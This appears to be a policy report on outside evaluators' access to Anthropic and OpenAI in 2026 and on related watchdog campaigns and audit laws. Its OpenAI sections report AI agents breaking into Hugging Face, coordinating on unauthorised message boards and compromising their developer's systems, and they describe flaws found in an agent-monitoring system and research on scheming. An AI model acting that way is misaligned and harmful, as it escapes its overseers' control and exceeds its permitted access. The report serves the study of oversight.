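| Assessment of research speed (5 November) | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the best evidence |
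| Review of the automated research section (5 November) | The private Risk Report and other internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered |
| Employee-level access (from October) | Access much like an employee's | Redact confidential material | No report yet by early November |

Anthropic left the first of these texts almost untouched, although it had the most power over it, and cut the assessment heavily. This is probably because of what METR had seen, since a short review based on a single document contains few secrets, while a report based on training data and forecasts for future models contains many. An evaluator that gains the right to publish without permission may therefore publish a smaller share of what it knows as its access improves. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms to govern METR's future work, but the better terms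 don't remove this problem.

Employee-level access could still fix some weaknesses of the assessment, in which METR had to request data and held interviews on topics fixed in advance. Someone with an employee's access can come across things they would not have known to ask for. They can also keep watching after a report is finished, which matters when the company trains a new model every month or two. A good test of how far the access goes would be whether the six can see how Anthropic divides its computing power, a check that was dropped in the autumn.

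Longer stays also bring the evaluators closer to the people they are judging. During the assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict of interest checked that person's work. These precautions were sensible for one case over eleven weeks, but six people who work alongside Anthropic's staff for longer will probably get more offers, at salaries METR can't match. Bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise face a similar temptation. METR refuses payment so that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but individual evaluators might still hope to earn money there later.

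### What the findings changed

METR's estimate immediately affected forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected powerful AI sooner, although he had made most of his own changes earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, compared the findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". METR was more cautious in its official review, calling it only plausible that the July models had passed the early-warning line. If Cotra is right, the finding bears directly on Anthropic's own rules, because a scaling policy ties safeguards to such thresholds.

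McCandlish, who is also the officer responsible for that policy, responded that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood against the policy, along with new steps on safety and security. He announced this on the day METR published its report, which may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic could equally have been planning the analysis already. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it harder for Anthropic to dispute the estimate later.

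Amodei's call for a slowdown doesn't show that METR influenced him, because he made it a month into the assessment, almost two months before METR published, and had access to everything METR saw. METR added outside support for his first concern, that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. People can easily dismiss a chief executive's warning about his own product as marketing, particularly just before a share sale. But investors might also welcome independent confirmation that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, so the company could benefit however people read the report.

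METR got more from this tie than any other organisation is known to have got from a frontier lab. It got internal measures of research speed, forecasts, and scores for three recent unreleased models, and it had long conversations with the people who knew most about them. This information was valuable because it changed the minds of a team that had started out sceptical. But METR did not see everything, and it never used the models whose progress it was measuring.

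It is too early to know how long the access will last. METR's harsh public review in May did not end the relationship, which then grew much closer. But Anthropic has not yet had a change of leadership or had to answer to public shareholders during that relationship. The pledge to admit evaluators is voluntary, and the assessment was a single project with an end date. Standing access for six staff is a firmer arrangement, provided Anthropic replaces those who leave with people METR chooses.

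When METR published, it could state its conclusion, say that the August report had understated the acceleration, and tell readers how much was missing. Its 2025 terms with OpenAI would have let that company block any conclusion that relied on private information. But METR could not show its evidence, so a government that wanted to act on the finding would have to trust METR or get the full report from Anthropic.

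## Dismissals and restricted access: outside assessors at OpenAI in 2026

METR also worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, for days or weeks at a time. With Redwood Research, it tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and it investigated how some of those agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the investigation. In November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors.

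### Six days in the office

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. METR then called for independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of serious incidents like this one. It wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour. It said their work would inform its own technical report, and that the two organisations would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement.

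METR's public call may have helped, but METR already had a researcher on site. Its test of the monitoring system began on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI presumably found it easier to bring in an organisation it had just negotiated with than to negotiate with a new one.

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times report, OpenAI first invited the team for two days and then asked it back twice, for six days in all. The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they stayed until ten each night.

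According to Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI gave the outside assessors about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment, as usual, but estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense.

Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have lacked one of its main findings.

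The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used AI models to analyse them, including models similar to those in the incident. Wijk found this analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the output often missed key details or was wrong. With more time, people could have checked more of the output themselves.

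### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all the data came from the week of 7–13 July. According to Greenblatt, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Also out of scope were agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important than the part his colleague had investigated.

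The team also couldn't use the unreleased model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the experiments METR had just asked for, such as testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August and ran to 91 pages. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. OpenAI published its own 38-page report at the same time, covering the whole two months in less depth. That report drew partly on the outside assessors' work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The public therefore got an independent account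 of the agents' cooperation and goals, but had to rely on OpenAI's own account of whether it had fixed the problem.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, compared this unfavourably with other industries. Inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property, and she saw no reason AI companies could not allow the same. METR, by contrast, thanked OpenAI in its report and acknowledged in a footnote that such work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", which an accident investigator with legal powers would not need.

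The terms for testing the monitoring system were almost the opposite. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

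This test had a clearer effect than the investigation. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. As at Anthropic, the evaluators saw more of the company's internal workings when they agreed to publish less about them.

### Three dismissals

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. He and Balesni were also lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring AI models through their written reasoning.

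Mowshowitz collects the public statements, many of them reported by the Wall Street Journal. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outsider, and that the company had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

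The researchers said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for their safety advocacy and that the stated reasons were a pretext. All three had recently voiced alarm in public. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Balesni had written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. OpenAI replied that the researchers' statements left out a further breach of trust, but it did not say what the breach was or whether it had told the researchers about it.

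These statements do not establish what information was shared, which organisation received it, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. The three had worked with METR and Redwood, but that does not show that either was the recipient. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees to tell whether that happened here. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's past conduct. He also accepts that OpenAI might have legal or ethical reasons for saying so little.

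### Why a few employees matter so much

A contract can entitle an outside organisation to see certain records, but someone inside the lab has to know which records exist, find them and explain them. That person may also have to argue for more when the first batch falls short. The Hugging Face team needed this kind of help. It went back twice for more data and met employees through introductions that OpenAI arranged. If the main contact leaves, the outside organisation keeps the same contractual rights but may no longer know what to ask for.

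Balesni described another way an employee can help, which is to remind colleagues of what the company has promised. In his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access to safety information. Sam Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer. An outsider can also quote a chief executive's promise, but a colleague can raise it before the company has settled its position.

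The dismissals may also make the remaining staff more cautious, even if OpenAI was right to act. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an assessor are allowed will probably have fewer of them. In a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

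METR's formal tie outlasted its contact, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks after news of the dismissals.

### The November agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. That same week, California sued the company over what the state called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Besides METR and Apollo Research, OpenAI chose Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models (interpretability). Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length, and Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio add details about contact with staff.

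| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward)? | How good and complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do models' internals show about problems in training? |
| Duration | Four months, six staff | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not stated |
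| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; test results; monitoring systems | Checkpoints, samples of training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, some unreleased; the tests and their results; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Not stated | Approved researchers | Goodfire's researchers work within OpenAI |
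| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Payment | Not stated | None, under METR's standing policy | Not stated | Not stated |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' aims, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not tried to in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The first report will cover the claim about training, and the second will cover the other three.

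OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the publication veto in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. But OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Almost any detail of how a lab trains its models could count as intellectual property, so this exception could seriously limit the first report.

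Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report it if it found one. If the records were unclear, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

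The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, and a careful assessor would want to confirm such a claim anyway. But an assessor who requests an attestation also reveals to the company what they have heard. Because the list of approved contacts is short, managers might be able to guess who said it. Employees have more reason to worry about that after the October dismissals.

Goodfire's agreement to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training looks more like a service to OpenAI than an assessment of it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its advice to OpenAI is no substitute for a public judgement on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

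### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September Altman had pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. The assessors get some of what employees have, including unreleased models, training data and, where an evaluation needs it, source code. But they work on an agreed subject for a limited time, and the company decides who they can talk to.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thought conversations with staff were important because "they help you find your blind spots." Messages between employees would also show what they worried about when they weren't preparing answers for an assessor.

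The narrow scope may matter more than either restriction. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across a company, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive". If the worst behaviour occurred outside the chosen training run, METR might never see it. OpenAI and METR had a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of monitoring, but had not settled its scope. Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

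Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He has a personal grievance, and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the main criticism. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which is a weaker commitment than the September pledge.

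OpenAI replied that there is no standard for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors could ask to meet employees who were not on the approved list. A short first phase is a sensible way to find out what works, especially since AI companies fear that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. Anthropic had announced employee-level access for six METR staff a month earlier, and OpenAI itself had let two outsiders examine internal code and talk to technical staff in the summer.

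### Apollo's path to OpenAI

Apollo Research began in 2023 with a focus on deceptive AI, especially models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to an early account by Apollo, its first work for OpenAI included looking for weaknesses in the company's fine-tuning service before launch. Apollo also tested o1 before its release in 2024 and published a paper with further results alongside OpenAI's safety document. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) lists TIME and The Times among the outlets that covered the findings.

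By 2025 Apollo was a regular tester of OpenAI's models. In a survey of labs' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as final release candidates. It named Apollo, METR and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. In September that year Apollo and OpenAI published joint research, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They designed tests for hidden misalignment, found behaviour consistent with it in several companies' models under controlled conditions, and tried an early method of reducing it.

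Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints. It also lists an argument for outside assessment of whole training runs, which is close to what Apollo is now doing at OpenAI.

This record probably explains why OpenAI chose Apollo for this question. OpenAI's staff already knew how Apollo worked and had seen it handle unreleased models over several years. But joint research can't have been essential, because Transluce and Goodfire got agreements on the same day and the survey answer did not name either among OpenAI's testers. The record also doesn't explain the timing, since Apollo had been a trusted tester for about two years before it got this kind of access. The Hugging Face incident and the promises that followed are a more likely cause.

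Joint research also creates a conflict of interest. If OpenAI now trains its models with a method that Apollo helped develop, Apollo may have to judge whether its own method worked. Publishing the test procedures, or having a second assessor repeat part of the work, would reduce this conflict. Apollo also accepted less than the employee-equivalent access it had called necessary. It may reasonably have decided that four months of partial access was better than none.

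### By December 2026

After the November announcement, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Such data can help outsiders judge how quickly a lab's models are improving, which METR had studied at Anthropic. Anyone can analyse published figures without a tie to OpenAI. But perplexity reveals little about whether a model behaves safely, and outsiders can't easily check figures for unreleased models.

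The main results of the four agreements were not yet due. Transluce's six weeks would have ended on 28 December if it had started on the day of the announcement. Apollo's four months would have run until mid-March 2027 at the earliest, and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that its start date was still unknown. The changes that can already be linked to OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026 are the security repairs that followed the summer test.

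The assessors received or were promised access that others lacked. METR and Redwood could read the agents' private reasoning and, in the separate test, look closely at OpenAI's monitoring code. The November group was promised training records and unreleased models, though each assessor would see only the part relevant to its own project.

METR kept its tie to OpenAI after losing its technical contact and after the public dispute that followed. Apollo has kept its tie through several generations of models. Neither has a right to conduct another assessment, and the intended second phases for METR and Transluce still depended on further agreement with OpenAI.

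The assessors could publish some of what they learned, but the amount varied widely. METR could describe the Hugging Face agents' behaviour at length and say whether redactions mattered, while the public got only a summary of the monitoring test. Apollo may report unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what an employee tells it without other evidence or OpenAI's confirmation. None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a training run or delay a release.

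## Influence without a relationship: outside research, campaigns and law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which assessors to give access to in 2026 and largely set the terms. Other organisations tried to influence the labs without being invited, by researching public evidence, scrutinising company conduct and campaigning for laws. A tie is worth its drawbacks only if it achieves something these outsiders could not, so the other cases need to be compared with these.

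The comparison is rough because few groups that follow the labs closely have no connection to them. Some rely on former lab employees, and Epoch AI does paid work for several labs alongside its public research.

### Research from public evidence

Epoch can estimate how much computing power went into a model without the lab's cooperation. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, or work from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. The estimate is much less certain if the company publishes none of this information. In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025), Epoch counted the models that were probably trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Companies have to report such models to the European Commission themselves,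 so outsiders can use an independent count to notice omissions. Epoch also tracks the construction of the largest data centres through satellite images and building permits.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. The next month the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Few evaluators with lab contracts can point to such a senior reader, though reading a forecast doesn't mean acting on it. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. He no longer needed the company's permission to publish, but his time there gave the forecast some of its authority. A group with no former insiders would have found it harder to get the same attention.

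Outside researchers are at the greatest disadvantage when the important evidence is private. Forecasters using public evidence disagreed widely about how much AI was speeding up AI research, and most of METR's team did not accept that the speedup was substantial until they saw Anthropic's records.

### Scrutiny of company conduct

AI Lab Watch compared the labs' safety practices using what the labs had published, and that was enough for it to notice that METR had no special access.

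The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors leading AI companies, has been more confrontational. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee in 2025, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. It still published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its early days as a non-profit. Much of the report's material came from former OpenAI employees, through news articles, court filings and open letters, so the watchdog benefited from their ties to the company without having its own.

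In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, which OpenAI had not put in place.

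OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act independently over long periods. It said that substitute tests had shown no such ability and that its internal safety advisers agreed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the company uses substitute tests because it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

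The Midas Project could make this accusation without talking to anyone at OpenAI, because the law had turned a voluntary promise into a published commitment. But an outsider can't check the substitute tests or the advisers' reasoning. Nor can The Midas Project sue OpenAI for the penalty, since California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The campaign for SB 53 and the subpoenas

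Encode had only three full-time employees when it worked on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. Encode also supported New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

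Encode was one of several groups that helped win SB 53, which places a legal duty on every large developer, regardless of what the developer thinks of those groups. None of the evaluators that labs invited in can point to a comparable change.

While legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, Johnston and The Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk over the company's original non-profit mission. Encode had filed a brief in that case supporting some of Musk's arguments.

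In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported that Calvin said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI also asked about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and about communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin answered that no such documents existed.

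Calvin believed that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather evidence and published an excerpt that he said contained all the document requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

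It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding a group that had taken his side in court, but it is much harder to see what Calvin's private communications about a state bill could reveal about Musk's case. Encode refused to hand over any documents because Musk does not fund it, and by October OpenAI had not responded. The direct damage may therefore have been small, but Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and an organisation of one or three people has nobody to spare for a legal dispute. A lab can put pressure on a partner by threatening its access, but Encode was vulnerable even though it had no access to lose.

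### Testing without permission

People who test models without an invitation risk losing access to them. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account and then the new ones he opened to continue the work, as he and Gary Marcus recounted in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

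Companies have a reason to act quickly in such cases, because someone testing a safeguard sends the same prompts as someone trying to defeat it. The companies' terms of service usually forbid both. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose their account and, in principle, be sued. These risks discourage careful people more than malicious ones.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith safety research that follows the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. An independent party could review applications or hear appeals, so companies would not have to trust everyone who claims to be a researcher. The proposal would also have helped people whom the labs' own access programmes leave out, since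 a company has little reason to invite its harshest critics.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of this protection. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent researchers free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the models or publishing their findings. In return, the researchers must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public, and must follow the lab's procedure for reporting flaws. A lab can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, whereas OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include no comparable limit.

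### Replacing the invitation with a duty

The Code also requires a lab to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk before release, in addition to running its own tests. The lab is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The lab chooses the evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify who pays them. It also doesn't define "appropriate" access, the gap that Charnock and colleagues tried to fill. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, still bind it. Labs can use the Code to show that they comply with those duties.

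Illinois passed the first US law requiring audits of frontier AI developers. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Developers must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports, and that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

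An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included audits, but legislators dropped them. As introduced in 2025, two other California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the state approve private bodies to certify models, respectively. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that sought it would gain some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill, in that form, required labs to give auditors access.

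The most ambitious proposal is the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside review. Under one, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor annually to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer could pay the auditor, but the amount could not depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. This last rule would have prevented Meta, for example, from hiring Scale AI as its auditor after buying 49% of the company.

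Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the company follows them. Its review would include models used only inside the company.

Under the bill, a verifier that finds a weakness would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not revise its safety case before the government saw the criticism. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it intends to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

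Some of these terms would address problems METR had at Anthropic and OpenAI. The verifier would be entitled to access unredacted records and staff, and would have to describe any important limit on its access. The developer could still remove trade secrets, but it would have to justify each redaction. Officials could read the full report and ask for a review if they thought a redaction was too broad. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

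| Rule | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What the lab must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Lab chooses; payment left open | Models and information to outside evaluators, with "appropriate" access | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No evaluator required | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No evaluator required | Similar public documents | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
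| Illinois SB 315 | Developer hires the auditor, so presumably pays | Compliance with the law; unredacted materials | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer chooses and may pay, regardless of the result | Compliance with its own framework | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer chooses from licensed organisations and hires one | Adequate safeguards, including for internal use | Not law |

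Every rule that requires an evaluator lets the developer choose it, so a company could pick a lenient one, as companies have done with financial auditors. The FRONTIER Act would address this mainly by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress would also get an annual report on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That would help honest organisations that could never afford the damages, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

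Fathom (2026), a non-profit that says it developed the verification model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. It also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and by December its future was uncertain. OpenAI supports mandatory third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The original text would have barred states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill could have blocked the Illinois audits before the first one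 took place.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the industry's objection that different state rules are costly. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves her chances, but she will need to reintroduce the bill if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it.

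### Do outsiders and insiders help each other?

Campaigners sometimes argue that outside pressure strengthens employees who want their company to behave better, and the subpoenas are a test case. After Calvin described them publicly, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He urged OpenAI to engage constructively on bills like SB 53. Calvin's account gave him an occasion to speak, and other employees could see that a senior colleague shared their concern.

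It is less clear whether Achiam gained any power to change what the company did. Kwon defended the subpoenas the same day. OpenAI seems to have stopped pursuing Encode's documents, but it had gone silent before Achiam spoke. Outside pressure can also make life harder for insiders if managers see them as allies of the company's opponents. A law may help them more reliably. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, and send their officers and directors a quarterly summary.

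Companies and their partners often say that laws will be better if people with inside knowledge help write them. OpenAI knew more than Encode about how it tested its own models. When it wrote to Newsom's office about SB 53, it asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU Code. This would have saved duplicate paperwork, but Calvin thought it could also have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. The final law has no exemption that broad.

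OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law is a better test, because the company was proposing duties for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". An outside organisation had spotted a practical gap in the company's plan. The same lack of methods threatens the FRONTIER Act, which would leave applicants for a verifier's licence to propose the methods themselves.

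Inside knowledge may have helped with Trahan's revision, which Politico reported would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan published her outline two weeks after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out. There is no public evidence that her office relied on the assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing the subject for months. If her office did rely on it, the knowledge reached Congress through an evaluator that could publish its conclusions without either company's approval.

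### What a group can do without a tie

These organisations got very little from the labs that others lacked. The Midas Project read a safety framework that anyone could read, and Epoch's satellite images show buildings but not what happens inside them. They did have time to study material that most people ignore and, in some cases, the memories of former employees. Those memories go out of date. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI before its first reasoning model came out.

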